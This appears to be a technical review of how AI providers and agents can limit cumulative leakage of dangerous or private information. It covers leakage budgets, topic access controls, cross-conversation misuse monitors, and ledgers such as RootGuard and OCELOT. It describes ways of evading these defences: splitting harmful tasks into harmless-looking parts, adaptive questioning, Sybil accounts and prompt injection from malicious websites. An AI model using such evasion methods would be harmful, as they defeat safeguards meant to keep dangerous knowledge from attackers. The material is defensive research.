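The logarithm counts how many times the belief has doubled. On its own, it would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying it by the final belief gives 0.03 bits for the first and 2.9 bits for the second.

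Mutual information adds up the same expression over all possible answers, including harmless ones. Suppose a querier considers four answers equally likely and only one is dangerous. If the replies make the querier certain of the dangerous answer, the impermissible leakage and the sum over all answers are both 2 bits. If they make the querier certain of a harmless answer, the sum over all answers is still 2 bits because the querier's uncertainty has fallen just as far, but the impermissible leakage is zero because the querier is no closer to doing harm. Harmless replies like these would also use up a budget based on mutual information.

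### A limit on the whole series

A provider's censorship mechanism is the rule that decides which replies reach the user. It gives a (k, ε) guarantee if the expected leakage (averaged over the replies the model might give) from any k questions is at most ε bits, for every starting belief on a list the provider draws up. This ε is not the privacy loss of differential privacy.

Nobody can check every possible combination of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues derive the limit from a guarantee for single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, their composition theorem gives

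leakage over k answers ≤ kε + Σ I(answer j; answers 1 to j − 1 | secret), with j running from 2 to k

The second part measures how much each answer depends on the earlier ones for a given secret. It accounts for all 10 bits in the earlier example of a secret hidden by a random number, where kε is zero. The second part is zero if there is a single true value and every answer follows from it by a fixed rule. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a provider can't assume this part is zero.

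The mechanism they propose is a weighted coin toss. The provider passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, where

t = leakage allowed per answer / leakage of the worst single answer

or 1 if that is smaller. As in simulatable auditing, the decision to refuse doesn't depend on what the reply would have said, so an empty reply reveals nothing.

Suppose the most revealing reply would raise a querier's belief from 25% to 50%. That reply would leak 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. Suppose also that the provider wants to leak at most 0.5 bits in total over ten answers, and that the dependence between answers is zero. Each answer may then leak 0.05 bits, so t = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the provider withholds nine replies in ten. It does this to everyone because it can't tell who is dangerous.

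If the provider allows 100 questions within the same total, t falls to 0.01. Either way, a user who asks all the permitted questions gets one real reply on average. Some users get more, because the guarantee limits only the average. With ten questions at t = 0.1, about 35% of users get no real reply and 26% get two or more.

### What the guarantee costs and assumes

Glukhov and colleagues prove that under this mechanism, if an empty reply is worthless, an honest user's expected benefit from a question is t times what it would otherwise be. At t = 0.1, the user loses 90% of the expected benefit. Asking again doesn't help in the long run, because each attempt uses up one of the k questions.

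A second theorem limits what an honest user can learn from a reply under any mechanism that keeps the leakage of a single answer within ε. The limit is ε plus two amounts. The first is what the user would still not know after learning the dangerous answer, and the second is how much the reply raises an adversary's confidence in harmless answers. For a vaccine researcher who needs exactly the fact that an attacker needs, the first amount is zero, so no mechanism can give the researcher that fact and keep it from the attacker unless the provider knows which of them is asking.

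The most doubtful assumption is that the provider can list what adversaries already believe. Suppose a reply rules out half of the remaining possibilities and so doubles the belief in the dangerous answer:

| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage | t needed for 0.05 bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.02 bits | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.5 bits | 0.1 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 bit | 0.05 |

A provider that prepares only for beginners, who start at 1%, would answer every question. An expert who starts at 50% could then learn 1 bit from a single reply, which is 20 times the limit. If the provider prepares for the expert, it has to withhold 19 in 20 replies from beginners too. Public statistics could supply the starting belief for Bob's birthday, but there are none on what would-be attackers know.

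The provider also has to know the most revealing reply the model could give to any question, which it can only estimate for free text. The theorem assumes the questions are fixed in advance, but the most successful attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests used each answer to choose the next question.

The composition theorem appears to need a correction. Suppose a querier considers answers A, B and C equally likely, and only A is dangerous. One reply rules out B and another rules out C. Each reply alone raises the querier's belief in A from 1/3 to 1/2, which leaks 0.29 bits. Together they make the querier certain of A, which leaks 1.58 bits. The theorem allows only 0.58 bits, since the true answer determines both replies and the dependence term is zero.

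The last step of the proof sums over all answers. Ordinary mutual information obeys the rule for that sum, but the leakage measure counts only the dangerous answers. The proof also averages over the replies that the querier expects, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it (0.53 bits against a limit of 0.39). With that kind of averaging, the plain sum is valid if the provider's list includes every belief a querier could reach along the way. But a longer list can only make the worst reply worse and t smaller.

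The theory is therefore more useful as a definition of what a topic budget should achieve than as a way to choose t.

### Assigning questions to topics

If a provider tossed the coin for every question, it would also withhold nine in ten recipes. So it has to decide which questions bear on the dangerous topic, and it can't list them all. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can know every harmful aim in advance, so any written policy is incomplete and test results probably overestimate safety.

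Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting the model's answers into categories by subject and level of risk. Experts would divide broad subjects into smaller pieces of knowledge and rate each piece by how often it serves harmless and harmful purposes. He considers three ways to detect the category of an answer:

- Separate models, each lacking certain knowledge, would be the hardest to trick, but a company might have to maintain dozens of them.
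- A single model could keep each category of knowledge in its own module, so that using the knowledge would reveal the category. Nobody has tested this.
- A separate classifier could read the answers. This is practical today, but the classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it checks, which attackers can exploit.

For biology, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which questions models refuse, divides material into three tiers. It recommends removing the most dangerous material from training data and refusing it to almost everyone, opening the second tier to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leaving the rest unrestricted. OpenAI uses a similar traffic-light system, according to *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

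These categories determine who may see an answer. A budget would also need a rule for how much to deduct, which is hard to set when a question belongs to several topics. Suppose two topics have limits of 0.5 bits each and a reply leaks 0.1 bits about both. If the provider deducts 0.1 from each limit, both run out after five such replies. If it deducts only 0.05 from each, the querier gets ten replies and learns up to 1 bit about each topic, twice the intended amount. Deducting the full amount from each limit is therefore safe, though an honest user whose work spans two topics will run out sooner.

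If a topic is too broad, a student taking a course could exhaust its budget. Narrower topics avoid this, but several of them may bear on the same dangerous question, and their limits then add up, as Apple's separate allowances did. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Dividing the subject differently would not help in that case.

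### Memory across conversations

A topic budget has to last as long as the querier remembers the answers. Most safety tests still cover only a single message or conversation, although research on longer records is growing. For example, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks what a model has disclosed over a whole session.

*SafeDream* (2026) keeps a running total of suspicion within a conversation. After each message, the program adds the message's risk score, subtracts the average score for harmless conversations, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose five messages score 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2 after the subtraction. The total rises to 6 after the second message and returns to zero after the fifth. A leakage budget would still count the first two answers, because the querier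 still knows whatever they revealed.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a memory that covers all of one user's conversations. A record of only the most recent requests loses older ones, so their program kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old. A language model then read these together and judged the user. They measured detection as the probability of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance level. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model they had trained for the task. False alarms increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

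Both judges date from 2024, and newer monitors do better on a related test. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the same scale when a user had divided a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. But all the monitors were poor at flagging harm at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A budget needs to get this timing right, because it has to stop the answers before the querier has learned enough. The study also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless records, which would mean up to 100,000 false alarms a day in a service with a million harmless conversations a day.

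OpenAI has published parts of its tracking policy in *Safety checks*. The company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets errors and a warning, and loses access if it continues past a set time, usually seven days. Developers whose products serve many people can send a code for each user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The codes are optional and don't carry over between OpenAI's services or sessions unless the developer sends the same one each time. OpenAI can't currently unblock a code. It asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since Sybil accounts would defeat the block.

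In ChatGPT, a model writes short notes about earlier warning signs and uses them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the notes and related training improved safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others that spanned several conversations. The notes cover only violence and self-harm so far, and OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and computer security.

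| System | What it keeps | What the record covers | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeDream* | Suspicion above the normal level | One conversation | Until harmless messages bring the total to zero |
| Brown and colleagues: request memory | Up to 30 suspicious requests | One user | The user's whole history |
| OpenAI: risk levels | Repeated high-risk requests | An organisation, or one user if the developer sends a code | Usually seven days before access stops |
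| OpenAI: safety notes | Earlier warning signs | One person's ChatGPT conversations | A limited time |

All four record how suspicious a user looks. A leakage budget would record how much the user has learned, which can be very different. A curious student may learn a lot without looking suspicious, while someone who makes ten crude requests may be refused every time and learn nothing.

OpenAI's reasons for monitoring patterns of use would also support a budget. According to NTI, OpenAI expects that misuse in biology would take weeks or months of sustained use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its most capable widely released model, treats a single reply that gets past them as less worrying, because an attacker would probably need repeated help. The card also warns that in computer security, users can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts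 and products. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

For biology, OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". This hinders honest users far less than the coin toss does. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrongly refused about 2% of harmless biology requests, compared with the 90% withheld by the coin toss at t = 0.1. But friction sets no upper limit on what a persistent querier can learn.

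### Allowances for verified professionals

Given the utility theorem, the one good way left to help the vaccine researcher is to find out who is asking. Wybitul suggests requiring an identity check for moderately risky categories, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user, and a professional certificate for the riskiest ones. He estimates that even if every question about disease-causing organisms required verification, this would affect only 0.85% of all queries. The burden would be uneven, though, since a microbiologist might run into the requirement all day. Some countries have no suitable certificates, and linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

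OpenAI already divides access in this way. According to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the public gets general explanations without the detail a novice would need to cause harm. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a biology model that the company offers only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security.

According to *BioTIER*, verification can fail because people share credentials or impersonate others, and because it is difficult to check a person's intent as well as their identity. OpenAI adds stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose. Verification also doesn't limit how much a person can learn from a category once they have access, so someone who steals their account can learn everything in it. Giving verified users a larger but finite allowance, like the row limits in DProvDB, would limit the damage. But the provider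 would have to set it high enough for a full research project, which may also be enough for an attacker.

### Sources outside the ledger

A company's ledger contains only its own answers. If two companies each limit a topic to 0.5 bits, someone who uses both may learn 1 bit or more. Models with openly available weights run on the user's own computer, where no company keeps a ledger. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and these open models were enough to solve most existing safety tests. For a harder test, they had 1,227 candidate questions that safety-trained models refused. Of these, only 50 biology questions and some on computer security were also too hard for two weaker open models.

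Textbooks and search engines also change the starting belief, as the photo of Bob's party did. If a textbook has already raised it from 25% to 50%, a reply that doubles it leaks 1 bit, but a ledger that starts from 25% records only 0.5. The ledger can also record too much, when the model's reply contains only what a search engine would have shown. Deducting that reply from the budget leaves honest users with less for other queries and hardly hinders an attacker.

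The ledger matters most for knowledge that people can't easily get elsewhere, and advanced models have some of it. OpenAI tested Astra on errors in laboratory procedures that scientists had written from experience and that were not available online. It scored 48%, while 36% was enough to beat four out of five experts. A topic budget could limit access to such knowledge as long as no open model can supply it.

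## Linked questions: derived values and divided records

A topic budget depends on sorting questions correctly, which is difficult even when the secrets are plain numbers. A ledger that records every answer can still undercount the leakage if several entries concern the same fact.

The simplest case is the same question asked repeatedly. Suppose a bakery sells 500 croissants a day, and its software agent adds random noise with a typical size of 8 before sending the figure to an outside service. If the agent draws new noise each time, the average of n answers has a typical error of 8/√n, which is 2 after 16 answers and 1 after 64. If it instead stores and repeats its first noisy answer, as RAPPOR did, the typical error stays at 8 however often the service asks.

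Storing answers works only if the agent recognizes a repeated question. The service might ask how many dozen croissants the bakery sells in a week, which is the daily figure multiplied by 7/12. If the agent treats this as a new question and adds new noise, the service gets another independent reading of the same number.

### Values that determine one another

The gross margin on a product is

margin = (price − cost) / price

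so any two of the three values give the third. Suppose a croissant sells for $4.00 and costs $2.40 to make, a margin of 40%. The bakery's agent keeps a separate budget for each value, and the budget for the cost requires noise of about 80 cents. The price is on the menu. If the agent then gives the margin with an error of 5 percentage points, the service can work out the cost to within 20 cents. That is four times as accurate as the budget for the cost allows, yet the ledger shows that nobody has asked about the cost.

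### RootGuard: adding noise once

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes RootGuard, a system for agents that send medical or financial figures to outside services. The user's agent lists the underlying values, called roots, then adds noise to each root once and stores the results. It answers repeat requests for a root with the stored number, and it calculates any requested value that depends on the roots from the stored numbers.

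For the bakery, the agent might store a noisy price of $4.20 and a noisy cost of $2.50. It would then give the margin as 40.5%. The service could have calculated this from the first two answers, so the third reveals nothing more.

RootGuard uses a form of differential privacy in which the protection depends on how far apart two values are. It divides each value's range into about 1,000 steps. One noisy answer can shift the odds between two possible values by a factor of at most e^(ε × number of steps between them).

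Anshumaan and colleagues prove that adding separate noise to a derived value can weaken this guarantee. Suppose x lies between 1 and 100 and a service asks for 1/x. Moving x by one step, from 1 to about 1.1, moves 1/x by 91 steps. At ε = 0.01, a noisy answer about x can shift the odds between those two values by a factor of 1.01, while an equally noisy answer about 1/x can shift them by a factor of 2.5. In the worst case, this formula multiplies the privacy loss by about 100. Near the top of the range, 1/x hardly changes with each step, so the answer reveals very little. A ledger that deducts the same ε for both questions is wrong by an amount that depends on the formula and the value of x.

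The experiments did not test this amplification, because the simulated attacker asked only for the roots. They used eight medical formulas, each based on two to four measurements, and records of 200 men per formula from a US health survey. The attacker knew how the noise worked. It asked a number of questions about one measurement, then finally requested everything needed for the diagnosis. The table gives the average error of its best estimate of that measurement at ε = 0.1.

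| Questions before the final request | Error with new noise each time | Error with RootGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

RootGuard protects better even in the first row because, under the other method, the final request gives the attacker a second noisy copy. In another test, the attacker spread its questions over all the measurements and also knew the population averages. The attacker's error fell from 10.2% after one question to 3.2% after 16 with new noise, but stayed at 13.2% with RootGuard.

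RootGuard also made the diagnoses more accurate. In one comparison at equal total budgets, the medical scores were off by 7.8%, against 20.3% with separate noise. A trial of 21,600 sessions, with a small language model acting as the user's agent, gave similar figures. Much of this gain comes from dividing the whole budget among the roots at the start. With two roots and a budget for five answers, each root gets 2.5 times the ε of a single answer.

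The user can't have both the full gain in accuracy and the full protection shown in the table. The reconstruction tests held the noise per value equal, and a larger ε also helps the attacker. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the attacker's error under RootGuard from 13.2% to 2.9%.

The same conflict arises when RootGuard divides its budget unequally, giving more to the measurements that affect the diagnosis most. The formula for one type of anaemia uses haemoglobin and the share of red cells in the blood, but not the red cell count, so the count gets the smallest possible budget. Dividing the budget this way improves the diagnosis, but it also reduces the attacker's error on the measurement with the largest budget from 22.4% to 15.1%.

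### Sixteen linked business questions

Small firms ask language models for advice about prices and costs that they want to keep secret. Several tools disguise the numbers before they reach the company that runs the model. Researchers usually test such tools on one prompt at a time, although the company can see every prompt sent from an account.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured what a company could learn from a series of questions. Real costs are secret, so they invented firms whose typical margins matched public figures, mostly from US tax statistics. Sixty firms each asked 16 questions, all of which included the price and cost of the same product. The simulated attacker knew how each disguise worked and what prices, costs and margins were typical for such a product. A guess counted as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the margin or 10%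 of the cost.

The table shows how often the attacker guessed correctly when the tool drew a new secret for every question.

| Disguise | Margin, 1 question | Margin, 16 questions | Cost, 1 question | Cost, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None seen: prior knowledge alone | 20.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| One secret multiplier for all amounts | 100% | 100% | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| A separate multiplier for each amount | 17.8% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 57.2% |
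| Substitutes that keep the numbers in order | 25.0% | 59.4% | 20.6% | 26.7% |

The first disguise reveals margins immediately. In one example, a jacket that sells for $104.03 and costs $90.01 appears with a price of $195.47 and a cost of $169.13, but the margin is 13.5% either way.

Using a separate multiplier for each question still reveals the true value, but more slowly. Each multiplier lies between 0.1 and 10. Suppose a product costs $90 and the first answer gives its cost as $810. The true cost must then be between $81 and $8,100. If a later answer gives it as $10.80, the true cost must also be between $1.08 and $108, which leaves only $81 to $108. The highest possible value is 100 times the lowest after one question, and typically about 1.7 times the lowest after 16. Knowing what such products usually cost narrows the range further.

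A tool that reuses its secret avoids most of this leakage. With separate multipliers, the attacker sees the same disguised price and cost each time and learns nothing more about them. Li and colleagues tested one attacker against the order-preserving substitutes. Over 16 questions, its success with margins rose from 23.9% to 53.9% when the tool used new secrets, but only to 24.4% when it reused one. Another attacker, which modelled the reused disguise more exactly, rose from 24.4% to 30.0%, but that increase is small enough that it could be chance.

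Li and colleagues also prove that a series of answers that reuses the same secrets reveals no more than one disguised copy of every value shown, as long as the values don't change and the choice of values to show doesn't depend on earlier answers. That copy may still reveal too much. For example, using one multiplier for all amounts exposes every margin, whether the multiplier is reused or new for each answer.

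If the disguise depends only on the order of the numbers, new secrets do no harm, because any number of questions reveals only that order. The version in the test instead placed each number on a fixed public scale, so every new substitute gave a rough estimate of the number's position. Li and colleagues found no public code and built this version from another team's description, so the original may behave differently.

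The researchers also tested the published code of Preempt, a tool that adds noise to numbers. At ε = 2, the attacker's success with margins rose from 18.9% to 51.1% over 16 questions. Preempt also leaks information because it chooses the range of possible outputs according to the size of the true amount. It can show 99 as 2 but can never show 100 as 2, so an output of 2 rules out 100. No finite ε bounds this leak. They suggest fixing the range in advance and storing one noisy value per figure, but they haven't tested either change.

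The recovery rates depend on invented firms and on an attacker that can tell which number belongs to which product, but they still show how misleading a test of one prompt can be. In a larger test of single prompts, the same kind of attacker had a success rate within 5 percentage points of what it achieved from prior knowledge alone, whether the defense was Preempt, the separate multipliers or the order-preserving substitutes.

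### Building on earlier releases

Reusing a stored answer handles an exact repeat, but two requests may also overlap in part. Education and income are related, for example, so a release about one reveals something about the other. Taylor and colleagues handle this by taking previous releases into account when choosing each new one. Their system looks for the most accurate release that keeps the mutual information within the two limits described earlier, one for each recipient and one for all recipients together.

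If a later recipient asks for the same thing as the first and has the same individual limit, the best response is to send the first release again. Any new release would have to satisfy both that limit and the pooled one, so it couldn't be more accurate than the first. A copy is just as accurate and adds nothing to the pooled leakage. DProvDB does something similar for analysts with different limits by giving them answers with correlated noise.

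Taylor and colleagues tried this on census records with three attributes. Four recipients asked in turn for education, income, age and education again. In one setting, each could learn at most 0.3 bits, and the pooled limit rose from 0.3 bits for the first release to 0.9 for the fourth. The fourth recipient got the first release again, so pooled leakage did not increase. A system that ignored earlier releases gave more accurate answers about income and age because it had no pooled limit, but at the fourth release it leaked much more and was no more accurate.

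The method requires the probability of every combination of attributes in the data and has to consider every possible series of earlier releases. If each release can take four values, there are 262,144 such series by the tenth request, so the method is practical only for short series or very simple data.

### Secrets divided among agents

So far, one system has held all the related values. If an organization instead divides its records among several AI agents, no agent can detect the connection between those values from its own data.

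*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One matches customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and the third has insurance claims. A querier learns from them that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. Although no agent holds this information, the querier infers that John is checking himself for an undiagnosed heart problem.

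The researchers created 119 scenarios with invented records. In each, the querier needed to combine answers from several agents, which revealed something sensitive in some scenarios and served a harmless purpose in others. The researchers gave the querier, the language model Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for which facts to collect, so the tests measured how well the agents protected the information rather than how well the querier could plan.

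At first the agents simply reasoned step by step about whether to answer. Patil and colleagues then tested two main defences:

- **Estimating the querier's knowledge.** Each agent considers the questions it has received, estimates what the querier already knows and refuses if its answer could complete a sensitive combination.
- **Voting.** The agents share their histories of questions and answers, though not their private records. They vote on each new question, and a single vote against answering is enough to block it.

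Both defences rely on a list of sensitive combinations that the agents receive in advance. The table gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the secret leaked, followed by the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | 68.9% / 68.9% | 65.9% / 65.9% | 29.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning with the list and past questions | 70.2% / 64.4% | 60.9% / 73.9% | 7.9% / 64.0% |
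| Estimating the querier's knowledge | 11.2% / 57.1% | 3.4% / 52.9% | 5.8% / 61.6% |
| Repeated votes by one agent | 2.9% / 57.4% | 7.3% / 61.0% | 18.9% / 65.6% |
| Vote among agents | 13.5% / 70.2% | 10.1% / 69.7% | 12.0% / 66.3% |

When relying on reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini allowed sensitive and harmless requests equally often. Giving them the list and past questions barely reduced leakage, but GPT-5 used the same information well. Asking the agents to estimate what the querier knew stopped most leaks in all three models but also blocked more harmless tasks.

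The vote among agents leaked somewhat more but preserved more of the harmless tasks. It is not clear how much the shared history contributed. A single Qwen agent that did not see the other agents' histories leaked less than the group when it voted several times and refused if any vote was negative. Refusing after a single negative vote probably explains much of the improvement.

The researchers also counted how often a system both blocked a sensitive request and completed the harmless task paired with it. Systems using the vote did both in 53% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 21% to 44% for reasoning alone. The gap between GPT-5 and the other two models suggests that newer models may do better, but the querier in these tests was also a fairly weak model. None of the defences sets a limit on leakage, because each refusal depends on a language model's judgement.

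A shared history also creates a new risk, because it collects the answers that the querier is trying to combine. Someone who breaks into one agent could find much of the secret already assembled there.

### What the ledger must know

To deduct the right amount from the budget for linked answers, a ledger needs a map of which values depend on which. RootGuard uses formulas for this. Some are public, such as the one for body mass index (BMI), and a service's description of its software may show that it calculates BMI from height and weight. Taylor and colleagues need a full table of probabilities, while Patil and colleagues give their agents a list of combinations. A ledger can use formulas or probabilities to calculate how much of the budget an answer uses, but it can use a list only to determine when to refuse.

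A ledger can be safe without a map of how values are related if it tracks privacy loss for the whole record. Suppose the bakery treats price, cost and margin as one record and gives three noisy answers, each with a privacy loss of ε = 0.5 for any change to that record. By the basic composition rule, the total loss is at most 1.5, however the values are related. A map can still save budget. If it includes the formula for the margin, the bakery can add noise to only the price and cost and calculate the margin from those noisy values, which lowers the maximum loss to 1.0.

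This doesn't work when each budget covers a single value, and that is when a missing link does damage. Suppose a patient is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms, which gives a BMI of 26.1. If the ledger lists BMI as a separate root, a service that already knows the patient's height can multiply a noisy BMI by the height squared to get a second reading of the weight, with an error of about 3 kilograms for each point of error in the BMI. The ledger still records only one release about weight. The same happens if one service asks for "glucose" and another for "blood sugar" and the agent doesn't recognize them as the same measurement. Anshumaan and colleagues assume that the agent identifies every sensitive value perfectly, so their results don't show how often such mistakes would occur.

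A false link has the opposite effect. If the bakery's ledger wrongly links staff rotas to costs, every question about rotas uses up the budget for costs. The accountant may then be unable to get a figure that would have been safe to release.

Linked values can also change over time. When the price of butter rises, the stored noisy cost of a croissant goes out of date. If the agent replaces it with a new noisy figure every week while the true cost changes by only a few cents, the service can average the figures almost as if the cost had stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that most of the gain from 16 questions with new secrets remained detectable when prices and costs varied by about 5% between questions, even though the attacker ignored the changes. A ledger therefore can't give a value a full new budget each time it changes slightly. The researchers didn't test whether a reused disguise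 still protects values that change.

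## OCELOT: a leakage ledger for a language-model agent

RootGuard protects numbers by adding noise, but an agent that books a flight mostly sends text, and an airline can't accept a noisy name or birth date. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) proposes a leakage ledger for such agents. It limits how much outside services can infer about a user during one task. If a message would reveal too much, the system first tries to send a less detailed version, and refuses only if no version will do. The paper is a June 2026 preprint, and Xie and Li ran all its tests themselves.

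A typical agent has two parts. A language model on a company's servers decides what to do next, and a program on the user's computer carries it out. OCELOT runs inside the local program and checks every message before it leaves. The company that runs the language model counts as a recipient, just as shops and airlines do.

### How OCELOT checks a message

1. A small language model on the user's computer, the defender, marks the parts of the message that could reveal a secret. For each part it states which secret is involved, how directly the part reveals it and whether the recipient needs it.
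2. The defender proposes to keep each part, generalise it, replace it with a neutral placeholder, black it out or remove it.
3. An ordinary program, the verifier, checks this proposal against written rules for the type of task. It also looks for parts that the defender missed, using text patterns and the form fields of the receiving service. It allows such a part to be sent only if a rule says that the recipient needs it.
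4. The verifier looks up a charge in bits for each remaining part and adds the charges together. It multiplies the sum by 1 for a service that the task requires, by 2 for one that may keep the data and by 4 for one that may be hostile.
5. If the charge would take the total past the budget, the verifier tries more restrictive versions. If none is both cheap enough and useful for the task, it refuses or asks the user.
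6. Otherwise, it sends the message and records the charge in a signed ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The verifier contains no language model because text from a malicious website can manipulate one. The defender can't set the charges. If it labels a part as a kind of secret with a lower charge, the verifier applies the highest charge among the kinds that the part could be.

### The flight booking

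In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find a morning flight from San Francisco to Boston for under $400 and to buy it with a saved card. The budget is 4.0 bits. The agent's search request to a flight broker contains no personal details and uses none of the budget. The airline needs the passenger's name (1.2 bits) and birth date (1.4 bits). Because the airline is a required service, sharing both uses 2.6 bits and leaves 1.4. The card details may go only to the payment processor.

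The same name and birth date would cost more with other recipients:

| Recipient | Multiplier | Charge | Within 4.0 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, which needs them | 1 | 2.6 bits | Yes |
| Broker that may keep them | 2 | 5.2 bits | No |
| Possibly hostile website | 4 | 10.4 bits | No |

All three would learn the same facts. The multiplier makes the budget run out sooner when the agent deals with recipients the user has more reason to distrust. For the broker, the birth date alone would use 2.8 bits, which is within the budget. The verifier would still require it to be generalised or removed, because under the rules a flight search doesn't need it.

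The charges in this example are placeholders, and they are far too low for a birth date that recipients don't already know. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, the leakage is:

| What the recipient gets | Dates still possible | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 1 | 14.8 bits |
| Year | About 365 | 6.3 bits |
| Decade | About 3,650 | 3.0 bits |
| Nothing | About 29,200 | 0 bits |

The table shows why a coarser answer can be a good alternative to refusal. A service that only needs a rough age can get the decade within a 4.0-bit budget. But the airline needs the full date, and counting that disclosure as 1.4 bits would be correct only if the airline already had a 38% chance of guessing the date.

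When a recipient must receive a fact exactly, a budget of a few bits can therefore limit only what everyone else learns about it. For this reason, Xie and Li leave out everything sent to required services when they measure leakage. The measured leakage can be low even if the airline knows the passenger's full name and birth date.

### Recorded charges and real leakage

OCELOT makes two claims. The first is that the charges in the ledger never add up to more than the budget. This holds whatever the defender does, because the verifier refuses any message that would break the limit. It would also hold if every charge were zero, so it does not by itself limit what the messages reveal.

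The second claim, that the charges are at least as large as the real leakage, rests on an estimate. For each kind of secret and each treatment, the procedure requires at least 500 sample messages with known secrets. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B, estimate the probability of each possible value of the secret from the treated messages. The leakage is the rise in the probability of the best guess, measured in bits. Xie and Li set the charge high enough to cover about 95% of cases, using whichever model gives the higher leakage.

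They then tested the charges against two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows how often the charge covered the measured leakage.

| Treatment | Models used to set the charges | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Generalise | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Replace | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Black out | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Remove | 100% | 100% |
| All | 96.6% | 92.1% |

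Coverage is lowest for the two treatments that pass on information about the secret. The overall figure is higher because it includes parts that the verifier blacked out or removed.

When charges were too low, they fell short by only 0.06 bits on average. The verifier also makes a second estimate of the leakage and rejects a message if that estimate exceeds the charge by more than a margin, which averages 0.18 bits. With the margin included, coverage against the stronger models was 95.3%.

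If undercharges occur independently, ten releases have a 56% chance of including at least one, but the expected total shortfall is only about 0.05 bits. This small shortfall is reassuring if real recipients are no better at guessing than the test models, but a recipient could use a stronger model or already have a file on the user. Changing the starting beliefs from equal probabilities to realistic population frequencies moved coverage by at most 1.2 points, but population frequencies don't represent a recipient who knows something about this particular user.

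### The tests

Xie and Li used five sets of test cases. They created one themselves, with 500 invented tasks averaging 14 steps, and adapted the other four from earlier work. They compared OCELOT with five existing defences:

- CaMeL and RTBAS control which data may go to which recipient.
- PrivacyChecker and *FlexGuard* (2026) judge each message separately.
- The fifth estimates how much each message leaks but doesn't enforce a limit.

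The table gives the range of average results across the five sets. The last two rows show variants built to test which parts of OCELOT matter.

| System | Leakage | Tasks completed | Runs above 4.0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.27–0.49 bits | 89–93% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0.43–0.83 bits | 49–67% | 0% |
| RTBAS | 0.89–2.31 bits | 70–84% | 16.4% |
| The two message filters | 0.72–5.21 bits | 73–90% | 37.9% and 41.3% |
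| Leakage estimator | 1.94–6.14 bits | 79–92% | 52.6% |
| Leakage estimator with a ledger | 0.88–2.34 bits | 68–84% | 7.2% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules as the defender | 0.66–1.63 bits | 72–86% | 0% |

OCELOT leaks an average of 0.31 bits on its own test set, which raises the chance of guessing a secret by about 24%. The estimator's 2.84 bits on the same set raise that chance sevenfold. CaMeL comes closest to OCELOT on privacy, but it completes far fewer tasks because it can only send a detail in full or block it.

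OCELOT's record of zero overruns in 22,585 runs is evidence that its charges were adequate in these tests, which the arithmetic alone could not show. Xie and Li present the result as confirmation of the arithmetic, but several of the other systems have no ledger, so the last column must report measured leakage. In another test, Xie and Li removed the rule that treats unlabelled parts as high-risk, and 14.3% of runs exceeded the budget even though the ledger still worked.

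The estimator with a ledger blocked any message whose estimated leakage exceeded the remaining budget, so its recorded total stayed within the limit. Actual leakage still exceeded 4.0 bits in 7.2% of runs because some estimates were too low.

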